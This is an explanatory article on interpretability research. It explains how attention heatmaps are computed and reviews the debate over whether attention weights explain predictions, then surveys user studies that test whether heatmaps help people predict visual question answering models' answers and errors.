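# User studies of whether attention heatmaps help people understand model predictions

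## What does an attention heatmap show, and how can one test whether it helps?

An attention heatmap colours the words of a text, or the regions of an image, by the attention weights of a neural network. Attention weights are non-negative numbers, summing to one, that set how much each word or region contributes to a weighted average inside the network. Machine translation systems began using them around 2015, and the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, computes them in every layer. Because each weight belongs to a particular word or region, the weights are easy to display, and many developers have offered heatmaps as explanations of a model's predictions. *Beyond the Beep* (2026), for instance, describes a system that anticipates traffic collisions from driving video and produces a heatmap of the road scene for each prediction.

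People usually look at attention heatmaps for practical reasons, such as predicting what the model will do with the next case, judging whether its current answer is wrong, or deciding how far to trust it. Whether the highlights help with any of these depends on people as well as networks, so only experiments with people can settle it. To interpret those experiments, readers need to know what the colours represent and how a test can appear to show a benefit that doesn't exist.

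### From scores to highlights

Take a film review of three words, "tedious, overlong film", and a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The network turns each word into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and computes a score for each hidden state. The softmax function then converts the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s_j)}$$

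Suppose the scores are 2 for "tedious", 1 for "overlong" and 0 for "film". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network multiplies each hidden state by its weight, adds the results, and feeds the sum to a final layer that outputs the prediction. A display program needs only the three weights to colour "tedious" strongly and "overlong" faintly, and leave "film" almost white.

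A viewer of the heatmap could easily miss several consequences of the formula. The weights are relative, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged, and some word always gets the largest share, even in a text where no word bears on the answer. The weights also have no sign, so the colour on "tedious" does not show whether the word pushed the prediction towards "negative" or "positive". Each weight applies to a hidden state, although the heatmap colours the corresponding word. In a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries information along, the hidden state at "film" already contains some information about "tedious". Finally, if the three hidden states are nearly alike, their weighted average is nearly the same whatever the weights are.

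A transformer repeats this computation many times over. Every position in the input has a query, which the network compares with a key at every position. The comparisons give the scores, softmax turns them into weights, and the weights average a further set of vectors, the values. Kadem and Zheng (2026) give the standard matrix form in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of the field:

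$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Each such computation is called an attention head. A layer runs several heads in parallel, and a network stacks many layers.

*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) illustrates its method on a vision transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Such a network cuts an image into square patches and adds one extra position that gathers a summary of the whole image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 patches and therefore 197 positions. Each head then has 38,809 attention weights, and the network has about 5.6 million, while a heatmap with one value per patch shows only 196 values.

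Somebody therefore has to choose. The usual starting point is the row of weights that belongs to the summary position, since the final prediction comes from there. The designer can take that row from the last layer alone and average the heads. Or the designer can use attention rollout, a method that follows the weights through the whole depth of the network by multiplying the layers' attention matrices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, writes it as

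$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{A^{(\ell)} + I}{2}$$

where $A^{(\ell)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$ and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the skip connection, the route by which each position's content passes a layer unchanged.

Ayyar and colleagues object that averaging lets heads with flat, uninformative weights dilute the strong ones. Their method keeps only the values well above each head's mean, then combines the heads. A second version also multiplies the weights by gradients for one chosen class, so the map for "dog" can differ from the map for "cat" in the same photograph. They tested plain rollout and both versions on the same network and the same photographs of Mexican buildings, comparing the maps with records of where people looked. The average correlation was 0.41 for plain rollout, 0.45 for the filtered map and 0.49 for the class-specific one.

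The choices differ in other applications. The collision system in *Beyond the Beep* uses layers 12 to 20 of its larger model and weights the video frames so that each counts about 0.61 times as much as the one after it. In language models, the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) receive a disproportionate share of attention regardless of their meaning, an effect called the attention sink. Dangal and Shakya (2026) had to exclude one distance from their measurements in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* because the sink dominated it. Mondal and Jagtap (2026) point out in their survey *In Transformer We Trust?* that raw weights also spread out in deeper layers, which makes it hard to trace a prediction back to particular words. Two user studies that both "show attention" may therefore have shown their participants quite different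 pictures.

### Other saliency maps, and two ways of being good

A saliency map is any heatmap of input importance, and most kinds don't use attention weights. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Leave-one-out methods delete a word and measure how the output changes. LIME, a widely used tool, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. Relevance propagation distributes the output score backward through the layers until every input has a share. Some user studies call these other heatmaps "attention maps," so a reader can't tell from the label alone what the participants saw.

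Different kinds of heatmap can disagree sharply. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, give the example of a sentiment model reading the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". Attention weights highlight "gorgeous" and "seductive", while gradients highlight "a" and "movie". Most readers would call the attention highlights the better explanation, but they would be judging by which words a person would find important, without examining the model.

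*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness that the field now uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what drove the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a convincing but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, since people may act on it.

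Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people. Measuring faithfulness requires changing the input or the network. Basu and Chakraborty keep only the highlighted words and check how much of the prediction survives. In their example, the model gives the full phrase a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. The highlighted pair also beats 46 of 50 randomly drawn pairs of words, a win rate of 92%. But the result depends on how the other words are removed. When Basu and Chakraborty replace them with words from unrelated texts instead of deleting them, the same pair preserves 39% of the signal and wins 68% of the time.

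They also checked whether more faithful highlights agree more with human judgments. On about 400 examples for each of three language models, they found no detectable correlation between the win rate and how much the model's highlights overlapped with words that human annotators had marked. Samples of that size could miss a correlation below about 0.14 but would be unlikely to miss a strong one.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

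For several years after attention came into use, few researchers examined the assumption that large weights mark the words responsible for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested it in *Attention is not Explanation*. Most of their models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. The texts ranged from film reviews to hospital discharge summaries. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should rank words roughly as other measures of importance do, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

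Neither expectation held up well. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.37 between attention weights and gradients on long film reviews. It averaged only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes of a task that separates posts about hockey from posts about baseball. Rankings made by deleting words one at a time agreed with attention weights about as weakly. When a simple encoder that processes each word on its own replaced the BiLSTM, τ rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. This suggests that once hidden states mix information from the whole text, the weight on a hidden state is weak evidence of how much the word at that position matters.

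Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights change predictions by altering only the weights and leaving the rest of the trained network alone. One negative review contained the phrase "what a waste of time", and the trained model gave a heavy weight to "waste". They found other weights, which stressed "was", that left the output at 0.01, as strongly negative as before. Randomly shuffling that review's weights moved the output by a median of 0.006. Such substitutes existed for many texts in every dataset except the hospital notes of patients with diabetes. In those notes, a few telltale words determine the prediction, and changing the weights did change it.

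Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the evidence on rankings convincing but objected to the substituted weights. They argued that a network learns its attention layer together with everything else, so weights put in by hand, separately for each text, are not weights that any trained model would have produced. They added that attention was only supposed to offer *an* explanation, and that the existence of another does not make it false.

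Wiegreffe and Pinter backed this up with tests. When they fixed all weights to be equal, scores on the two news tasks barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other, where 1 is perfect. Results on those tasks are therefore not evidence for or against attention. They also retrained the model from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. Next, they trained a whole network to imitate the original's predictions while making its own attention weights as different as possible from the original's. This worked, though the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had set by hand. Finally, they gave different sets of weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On the diabetes task, that model scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with the imitator's, so the original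 weights evidently carried information about which words matter. On a second medical task, however, the imitator's weights worked just as well, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that nobody should treat attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the large and rather scattered literature that followed. Two of the results it covers change how the earlier findings should be read. Vashishth and colleagues found that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the task. Altering the weights has little effect when a model classifies a single text, but it clearly hurts performance when the model translates or compares two texts. Neely and colleagues found that established explanation methods agree only slightly with one another. Both sides had accepted that attention disagrees with gradients, but this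 is a poor reason to single out attention if gradients and LIME disagree too.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has done more to change the question than to answer it. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, study a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". They argue that saying the model attended to the earlier "Sally" is not a useful explanation, because it leaves open why the weight fell on that word. To find out, they break the attention scores into parts. They had to intervene on about 3 to 10% of all heads at once to change the completion, partly because other heads compensated for the altered ones. A heatmap of any single head would not have shown most of this.

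Kadem and Zheng express a view now common among researchers who study the inner workings of these networks, that attention visualisations are good for suggesting hypotheses, which must then be tested by changing the network. The results of such tests have been mixed. Dangal and Shakya raised the attention on function words such as "of" and "the" by 16 to 24% in four small language models and saw no consistent change in behaviour. They confirmed the increase only over short distances in the text, so the result is less certain for long ones. Basu and Chakraborty found that attention did better than gradients on short texts across seven language models, and that the highlights that did worse than random words came mostly from gradients. But one model's attention highlights on an inference task had a win rate of 86% when the other words were deleted and 43% when they were replaced. Attention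 weights therefore carry some information about what drove a prediction, but how much varies with the model, the task and the test of faithfulness.

None of this shows whether heatmaps help people. Neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter ran an experiment with human participants, though Wiegreffe and Pinter note the omission and list human evaluation as future work. Viewers could get nothing from a perfectly faithful heatmap if they cannot read it or would have guessed the same words without it. They could also benefit from an unfaithful one, for example if the weights spread across more words whenever the model was about to make a mistake and viewers learned to notice this.

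That last kind of help requires the map to look different when the model is wrong, and it may not. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports on a language model that was told not to use a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. Averaged over heads and layers, the share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 in the failures and 0.012 in the successes, and the share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both. A single head might still separate the cases, but a viewer with the averaged heatmap could not tell them apart, however faithful the heatmap was.

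### Tests with people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) laid out the options in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. One can test an explanation on real users with their real task, on ordinary people with a simplified task, or on no people at all, through some formal property of the explanation. The experiments on faithfulness above are of the kind without people. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) warns that such tests are weak grounds for any claim about whether people understand an explanation. When people do take part, the experiments mostly use one of these tasks, with a heatmap for some participants or trials and without it for others:

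| Test | What the participant has | What the participant does |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | an input | predicts the model's output |
| Counterfactual simulation | an input, the model's output for it, and an altered version of the input | predicts the output for the altered version |
| Failure prediction | an input, in some designs with the model's output | predicts whether the model is right or wrong |
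| Reliance on advice | an input and the model's output | gives a final answer, taking the advice or not |
| Rating | an input, the model's output and an explanation | rates helpfulness, clarity or trust |

In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of part-based explanations for a model that identifies birds, uses this scoring. Participants get credit for naming the bird the model named, even if they don't know the correct one, and get none for naming the correct bird when the model named another. When there are only two possible outputs and the participant knows the true one, forward simulation and failure prediction are equivalent. With hundreds of possible outputs, forward simulation is harder, because sensing that a model will fail is much easier than predicting which wrong answer it will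 give.

Counterfactual simulation has two versions. In the version Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind, participants say what would have to change in the input to get a different output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) altered the input and asked participants to predict the new output, which is easier to run at scale and to score. Most later work uses their version, and "counterfactual simulation" refers to it here. It comes closest to testing whether the viewer knows *why* the model gave its answer, because someone who believes that the word "tedious" decided the answer should expect a different output once "tedious" is removed.

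In a reliance test, participants answer questions with the model's answers as advice, and the experimenter records how often they follow this advice. Calibrated trust means relying on the model when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output. Many studies also report how often the person and model together answer correctly. This accuracy matters in practice, but it can rise merely because people defer more to a model that is better than they are.

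Ratings are the easiest measure to collect but the least direct test of whether a heatmap helps people understand a prediction. Hase and Bansal asked participants to answer "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7. A high rating shows that the explanation satisfied the participant, who may still be unable to predict what the system will do, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings were related to correct predictions. Much of the human evaluation that Bibal and colleagues review is similarly indirect. In one experiment, judges decided whether the three words with the largest attention weights were relevant to the prediction. In another, people highlighted important words themselves, for comparison with the model's weights. Both experiments measure the plausibility of the explanation. Confidence ratings can be more informative when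 a study reports them separately for correct and incorrect answers. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, participants' confidence averaged 2.95 on a four-point scale when they were correct and 2.32 when they were not, so they had some sense of when they were right.

A few researchers replace the human participant with a second neural network. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes work in which importance scores from one model guide the training of another, and the explanation counts as good if the second model then imitates the first better. Wiegreffe and Pinter used much the same principle when they gave attention weights to a simpler model. These tests show how much usable information the scores contain, but not whether people can extract it from a heatmap.

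### Control groups, and explanations that give the answer away

A score in any of these tests means little without a baseline. If participants with a heatmap correctly predict 75% of a model's outputs, they may well have predicted 75% without it when the model is accurate and the task is easy. The baseline can come from a separate control group that does the same task with no heatmap, or from the same participants before they see the heatmap. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the before-and-after design for counterfactual simulation. The predictor first gets the original input, the model's answer and the altered input, then gets the same information plus the explanation. The change in accuracy is the explanation's effect.

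Hase and Bansal's forward test adds a training stage to the same structure. Participants study 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predict its outputs for new inputs. They then study the same 16 examples with explanations added and predict the outputs for the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal credit any gain to the explanations, but some of it could come from seeing the examples twice. A parallel group that sees them again without explanations would show how much. For heatmaps, it is useful to add a third condition with random highlights or highlights borrowed from another input. If these help as much as the real ones, the attention weights contribute nothing, and the benefit comes from having colour on the page or from spending longer on it.

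In forward simulation, a heatmap can also leak the model's output. Suppose participants must predict a sentiment model's output for the review "beautifully shot but tedious", and the heatmap for that review highlights only "tedious". They will guess "negative" and probably be right, but they may be no better at predicting the output for the next mixed review. Some explanations leak far more. LIME's standard display includes the model's predicted probability, and a class-specific map that highlights only the dog in a photograph of a dog and a cat practically reveals the answer. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and prediction. In their own forward test, participants see explanations for one set of examples and predict the model's outputs for another. In their counterfactual test, participants see an explanation for the original input and predict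 the output for an altered version.

The objection does not apply to every test. In tests of failure prediction and reliance, participants may already have the model's output, in which case the heatmap cannot leak it. Users would also see a heatmap for the case they are judging in practice. The relevant question in these tests is whether the heatmap helps participants tell good outputs from bad ones, and base rates matter in answering it.

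### How a heatmap can raise the score and teach nothing

Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 cases, and a viewer has to judge whether it is right or wrong on each one. The viewer cannot tell which cases the model gets right, but generally trusts it and says "right" 80% of the time. On average, that gives 56 correct judgments on the 70 cases where the model is right and 6 on the 30 where it is wrong, for a score of 62%. The viewer is then shown a heatmap that looks sensible on every case, trusts the model more, and says "right" 95% of the time. The correct judgments are now 66.5 and 1.5, for a score of 68%. A study that reported only the total score would show a six-point gain, even though the viewer still cannot tell when the model is right.

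In general, if the model is right on a share $p$ of the cases and such a viewer says "right" on a share $q$ of them, the expected score is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

For any model that is right more than half the time, this grows with $q$. The best policy for a viewer who knows nothing is to say "right" every time, which scores 70% here. Scoring the two kinds of case separately brings out what happened:

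| Viewer | Correct on the 70 right cases | Correct on the 30 wrong cases | Total score | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap, cannot tell cases apart | 80% | 20% | 62% | 50% |
| Heatmap, cannot tell cases apart | 95% | 5% | 68% | 50% |
| Always says "right" | 100% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| Can partly tell cases apart | 70% | 60% | 67% | 65% |

The viewer in the last row catches 18 of the model's 30 errors but has a lower total than the viewer with the heatmap, who catches one or two. The average of the two rates correctly ranks the viewer in the last row higher, and it stays at 50% for anyone who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, however much they trust the model. The same split applies to reliance on advice. If the heatmap raises acceptance of wrong outputs as much as acceptance of right ones, it has increased trust without calibrating it, and the extra acceptances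 of wrong outputs are overreliance.

Another remedy is to choose the test items so that the model is right on exactly half of them, as Hase and Bansal did. With $p = 0.5$, the formula gives 50% for every value of $q$, so a change of opinion about the model no longer affects the score. But the test is less realistic, because participants see far more errors than they would in real use. If they know this, as Hase and Bansal made sure theirs did, they may be warier than ordinary users.

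Scoring correct and wrong outputs separately takes more data than scoring them together, because wrong outputs are rarer. If one viewer judges 30 wrong outputs without the heatmap and 30 with it, a drop in the share caught from 20% to 5% means catching one or two errors instead of six, which could happen by chance. A study therefore has to pool many participants or collect many model errors to show that a heatmap made people worse at spotting them.

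## Do attention maps help people foresee the answers and mistakes of a visual question answering model?

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a written question about an image, such as "What color is the umbrella?" The task suits experiments on heatmaps because anyone can judge the answers, the models of the late 2010s made many mistakes, and most of those models computed attention weights over image regions, which researchers could lay over the picture. Published conclusions range from no benefit to a substantial one. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what participants saw and already knew when they made their predictions.

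### Learning a model's habits, with and without maps

*Do explanations make VQA models more predictable to a human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest of these experiments, with 28,000 responses from 280 workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. The model chooses among 1,000 possible answers and has some regular quirks. When asked for the colour of a soda can, it may name the dominant colour of the whole scene, even if there is no can. In many cases it uses only the first few words of the question. A person could in principle learn these quirks and use them to predict what the model will do.

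Some workers predicted whether the model would be right without seeing its answer (failure prediction), and others picked the exact answer they expected from the model's list (forward simulation). Each worker saw 100 images, all with the same question, which was one of seven, including "Is it raining?" and "What time is it?" The first 50 images were for training and the other 50 were for the test. In the feedback conditions, workers learned after each training image whether the model had been right, or what it had answered. Nobody got feedback during the test.

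Without feedback, workers predicted failures with 62.66% accuracy, slightly better than the 58.29% they would have scored by always predicting that the model would be right. Feedback raised their accuracy to about 76%. In forward simulation, it raised accuracy from 21% to 51%. Part of this second gain came from learning which answers the model gives most often, since always choosing its most common answer to the question would score 31%. The other 20 points must have come from noticing how the answer varies with the image. For example, workers learned that the model answers "What time is it?" with periods such as "daytime", and that it estimates the number of people from the general layout of a scene.

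Chandrasekaran and colleagues then added one of three displays. The attention heatmap coloured the image and the words of the question according to the model's attention weights. Grad-CAM, a saliency map computed from gradients, marked the regions that supported the model's preferred answer. A bar chart showed the model's five highest probabilities without naming the answers. Some workers saw a display together with feedback, in both phases or in training only, and others saw one during the test without having received any feedback. No display made a significant difference in any arrangement.

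The study had at least ten combinations of task, feedback and display, so on average each had fewer than 30 people. A benefit of two or three points could have gone unnoticed, though one as large as that of feedback would probably have shown up. The researchers also trained several programs to predict the same model's failures, and the scores suggest what the displays had to offer:

| Who or what predicted failures | Accuracy |
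|---|---|
| Always "right" | 58% |
| People without feedback | 63% |
| People after feedback on 50 images | 76% |
| Threshold on the model's confidence in its top answer | 60% |
| Network given the five highest probabilities | 61% |
| Network given question and image features | 65% |
| Network given question features and the Grad-CAM map | 73% |
| Network given all 1,000 probabilities | 81% |

The bar chart contained little useful information, since even a network trained on the same five numbers got only 61%. But a network did eight points better with the Grad-CAM map than with ordinary image features, so the maps evidently contained clues to the model's mistakes. People did not find these clues in 50 examples, whereas the network had learned from two thirds of a large dataset. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention in a footnote that when they tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy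 to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

### A gain on wrong answers

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, came to a more favourable conclusion. They divided 90 people into six groups of 15 and had them predict whether the model would fail, over 10,513 trials in total. Before predicting, the control group saw only the image and the question. After every prediction, all groups saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers with their probabilities. The questions varied from trial to trial, and none asked for a number or a yes or no.

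The five other groups saw quite different things:

- One group saw a heatmap of the model's own attention weights, and another saw the same heatmap and could then edit it.
- A third group saw highlights on whole objects. These came from a second network with a different image encoder, so they did not show what the answering model had attended to.
- A fourth saw labelled boxes, a diagram of how the objects relate to one another, and a sentence. Human annotators had supplied the labels and descriptions, and the model's attention weights only determined which ones appeared.
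- The last group saw all of these explanations.

Accuracy was higher in every explanation group than in the control group. According to the paper's text, the gain was significant only when the model's answer was wrong. The p-values under the chart are 0.061 for right answers, 0.0001 for all trials and below 0.0001 for wrong answers, which would make the overall gain significant too.

These p-values are hard to take at face value. Alipour and colleagues describe a chi-squared test on the presence of explanations and the accuracy of predictions, and they mention no adjustment for repeated trials by the same person. Such a test treats all trials as independent. But some people guess better than others, or are more suspicious of computers, so 100 predictions by one person contain less information than one prediction each by 100 people. A common correction divides the test statistic by the design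 effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in accuracy that comes from differences between people. In this study, $m$ averaged 117. If $\rho$ were as low as 0.05, the design effect would be 6.8, and in a comparison of two conditions a p-value of 0.0001 would become about 0.14. The real $\rho$ could be smaller, and the p-value for wrong answers could be far below the 0.0001 that the chart gives as its upper limit, so the effect may well be real. The evidence for it is just much weaker than 10,513 trials would suggest.

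The groups also differed in experience. Sessions lasted an hour, and people did as many trials as they could. Members of the control group averaged 275 trials, while members of the group given all explanations averaged 56. Since each trial ended with feedback, the control group had far more opportunity to learn about the model, which should have made the explanations look less helpful, though it also had more opportunity to get bored.

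If explanations simply made people warier of the model, we would also expect them to improve only on the questions it got wrong. If the model failed on more than half of these rather hard questions, that wariness alone would raise their total score too.

Before each prediction, participants rated how much the explanation helped them. Higher ratings went with better predictions when the model was right and worse predictions when it was wrong. (The chart's caption and the text differ on which panel is which, but the paper's conclusion repeats that the explanations people ranked as more helpful were more misleading when the system was inaccurate.) This pattern would make sense if people call an explanation helpful when it looks sensible, and then predict that the model will be right.

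### Editing the attention map

In the editable version, which Alipour and colleagues call active attention, participants looked at the model's heatmap, predicted whether its answer would be right, and then saw the result. Next, they drew a new attention map by hand. The program multiplied this map into the image features, which strengthened the regions they had marked and weakened the others, and the model answered again. Participants aimed to correct the first answer if it had been wrong and to change it if it had been right.

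In principle this is a better way to learn about a model than looking at a fixed picture, because people can see what happens when the attention changes. Participants in this group became more confident in their first predictions than those in the other explanation groups, but were less accurate on average. They got much better at predicting the answer after their own edit, though this was easier because they had already seen the model answer the same question. Alipour and colleagues suspect that one round of editing per question was too little. They also point out that participants could change only how the model used the image, while the answer also depends on the question. Someone who moves the attention to the right object and gets the same wrong answer learns that attention was not the problem, but does not learn what caused the mistake.

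Seeing every explanation at once did not help either. People in that group said afterwards that there was too much to take in and that the explanations sometimes contradicted each other.

### Looking in the right place and still getting it wrong

In 2021, Ray, Cogswell, Alipour and colleagues published another experiment, in which attention maps made practically no difference to how accurately people predicted whether a VQA model was correct. Participants' accuracy was 57.18% without a map and 56.87% with one.

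According to the researchers, viewers check whether a map highlights the region that matters for the question, and if it does, they conclude that the model probably got the answer right. This is reasonable, and it would work if models' mistakes usually came from attending to the wrong region. To test this, the team compared the model's maps with human attention maps from the VQA-HAT dataset, for which people had answered questions about blurred images by uncovering the parts they needed. The similarity averaged 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong.

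The consequence follows from Bayes' rule. For someone who has seen that a map is relevant, the odds that the answer is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{relevant})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{relevant})} = \frac{P(\text{relevant} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{relevant} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

If relevant maps are as common among wrong answers as among right ones, the first fraction on the right-hand side is 1, and seeing a relevant map should not change the viewer's belief about whether the answer is right. Even when maps for right and wrong answers are equally relevant on average, a very strange map might still be a sign of a mistake, but viewers would gain little from checking whether the map highlights the right part of the image.

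A model can attend to the right region and still answer incorrectly. When asked about the colour of an umbrella, it may find the umbrella but take the colour from the background, or give the colour that was most common in its training data. An attention map shows where the model took information from, but many errors happen in how the model uses that information. This also explains the odd ratings in the experiment by Alipour and colleagues. A map that highlights the umbrella looks helpful whether the answer is right or wrong, so it encourages the viewer to say "right" in both cases.

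Ray, Cogswell and colleagues used this account to design two tools, described in XAITK's *Generating Error Maps and Evaluating Attention and Error Maps*, the project's page in a public toolkit of explanation software. One is an automatic score that estimates how useful an attention map will be to people. A map scores well if it resembles the human attention map when the model is right, or if it points to regions likely to cause errors when the model is wrong. The scores correlated above 0.97 with how accurately people predicted the model's correctness, which fits the idea that viewers take relevance as a sign of a right answer. The page still calls people's actual accuracy the gold standard and doesn't offer the score as a replacement.

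The other product, the error map, comes from a separate network trained to predict whether the VQA model would answer correctly. Grad-CAM, applied to that network, finds the regions behind its prediction. An error map is therefore neither an attention heatmap nor an output of the VQA model. Unlike an attention map, it can mark a region that the model attended to and is likely to misinterpret.

When people saw attention maps and error maps side by side, their accuracy rose by 3 points, from 57% to about 60%, according to XAITK. The team's summary of the work cites an improvement over baselines "by an expected 30%", which is easy to mistake for the increase in accuracy. No group saw error maps alone, so the attention maps may have contributed to the gain, made no difference or reduced it. It would also have been useful to test people who saw the failure predictor's output as a plain number,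 to find out whether a heatmap of where the trouble lies helps more than the warning alone.

### Why the three experiments differ

The three experiments' results on attention maps alone agree more than their conclusions do. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no significant effect, and Ray, Cogswell and colleagues found a difference of a third of a point. The experiment between these two found a positive result, but it tested the presence of explanations in general, and most of the groups with explanations saw either more than a heatmap of the model's attention or something else altogether. Labels and descriptions written by human annotators could help in ways that a heatmap's colours cannot, because they tell viewers what is in the picture, and viewers who understand the scene better can more easily judge how hard the question is.

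How much people could learn from feedback also matters. In the study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, each worker dealt with a single question, and 50 rounds of feedback were enough to learn the model's habits on it. A map then had to improve the predictions of someone who already knew a lot. Alipour and colleagues drew on a pool of almost 4,000 pairs of images and questions, so what people learned from one trial was less useful on the next, and an explanation had more room to help. This can't be the full explanation, however, because workers who got a map but no feedback did no better than those who got neither.

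### When the explanation gives away the answer

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) reports much larger gains. Its system first answers the question. A second component then takes the image, the question and the answer, and produces a sentence justifying the answer and a map of the evidence. The map consists of the second component's attention weights, which are computed after the answer is fixed. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their system to a person explaining someone else's actions.

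In the test of failure prediction, participants saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer. They judged whether the model had answered correctly, which it had in exactly half the cases. A parallel test used photographs of people doing things such as mowing a lawn, and the model had to name the activity.

| Explanation shown | Questions about images | Activities |
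|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Text and map, trained on image descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Text only, trained on human explanations | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Text and map, trained on human explanations | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The 29-point gain on activities is much larger than any gain in the other experiments, and one of the paper's own examples suggests why. A woman is playing the cello, the model answers "guitar", and the written explanation includes the phrase "strumming a guitar". A participant who knows that the correct answer is "cello" can tell at once that the model was wrong. The system writes each explanation to justify the model's answer, so the explanation often reveals that answer, and the participant only has to compare it with the correct one. Real users can't make this comparison because they don't have the correct answer.

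It is harder to tell how much the map contributed. Adding it to the text raised accuracy by 8.5 points on questions and 4 on activities, but the system without a map also wrote worse sentences. For activities, human judges found its text at least as good as a human-written explanation in 21.4% of cases, compared with 38.2% for the full system. For questions, the figures were 40.1% and 45.1%. Some or all of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from the sentences. One result hints that the maps helped. On questions, the system trained on descriptions did better with a map than the system trained on explanations did without one, though the reverse was true on activities. Park and colleagues tested no group with a map alone, and they report neither the number of participants nor a significance test.

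*Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations in a version of Twenty Questions, in which the model picks a secret image and the player asks it questions to work out which image it is. A wrong answer can mislead the player, so it helps to know which answers to doubt. Over 1,469 games with 69 workers, attention maps alone brought no significant improvement. The most useful explanation was a set of related questions with the model's answers to them. This makes sense because players can check those answers against each other, which a heatmap doesn't let them do. For example, if the model answers that the man is surfing and also that there is no water, at least one of the answers must be wrong.

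A few correct explanations also helped players noticeably in games where most of the model's answers were wrong. Ray and colleagues report that explanations rated helpful improved performance, while incorrect or unhelpful ones could make it worse than having no explanation. This comparison needs some caution because players rated the explanations themselves, rather than being randomly assigned helpful or unhelpful ones, and a player who is doing well may find everything more helpful. Still, the harm from bad explanations is a reason to look at more than the average effect, which can be close to zero when maps help in some games and mislead in others.

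### Knowing what a model is good at

Besides predicting whether a model will get a single answer right, people may want to know what kinds of question it handles well, and attention maps have had one of their better results on this task. Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, asked people to rank four types of question by how well the model answered them. Both models in the study were best at questions about actions, followed by attributes such as colour, then objects, and worst at counting.

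Each participant saw 25 blocks of four questions, one of each type, and ranked them after each block. Everyone saw the model's top five answers and their probabilities, and half the participants also saw an attention heatmap before the answers. For an older model, the final correlation between people's rankings and the true order was 0.757 without heatmaps and 0.805 with them (p = 0.07). For a newer transformer-based model, whose heatmap averaged 12 attention heads, the final correlation was 0.611 without heatmaps and 0.921 with them, a highly significant difference.

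This result is encouraging but tentative, since each group had only ten people. The two groups without maps finished 0.15 apart, although the correct order was the same for both models, so part of the large gain may come from an unusually poor control group. The newer model was also almost equally good at actions (88%) and attributes (87%), which makes the correct order harder to discover. And someone who knows that a model counts badly still can't tell which of its counts are wrong. Still, heatmaps may be better suited to this task than to failure prediction. Over 100 trials, a viewer could notice that the maps focus on one object for some kinds of question and spread out for others, even if no single map reveals an error.

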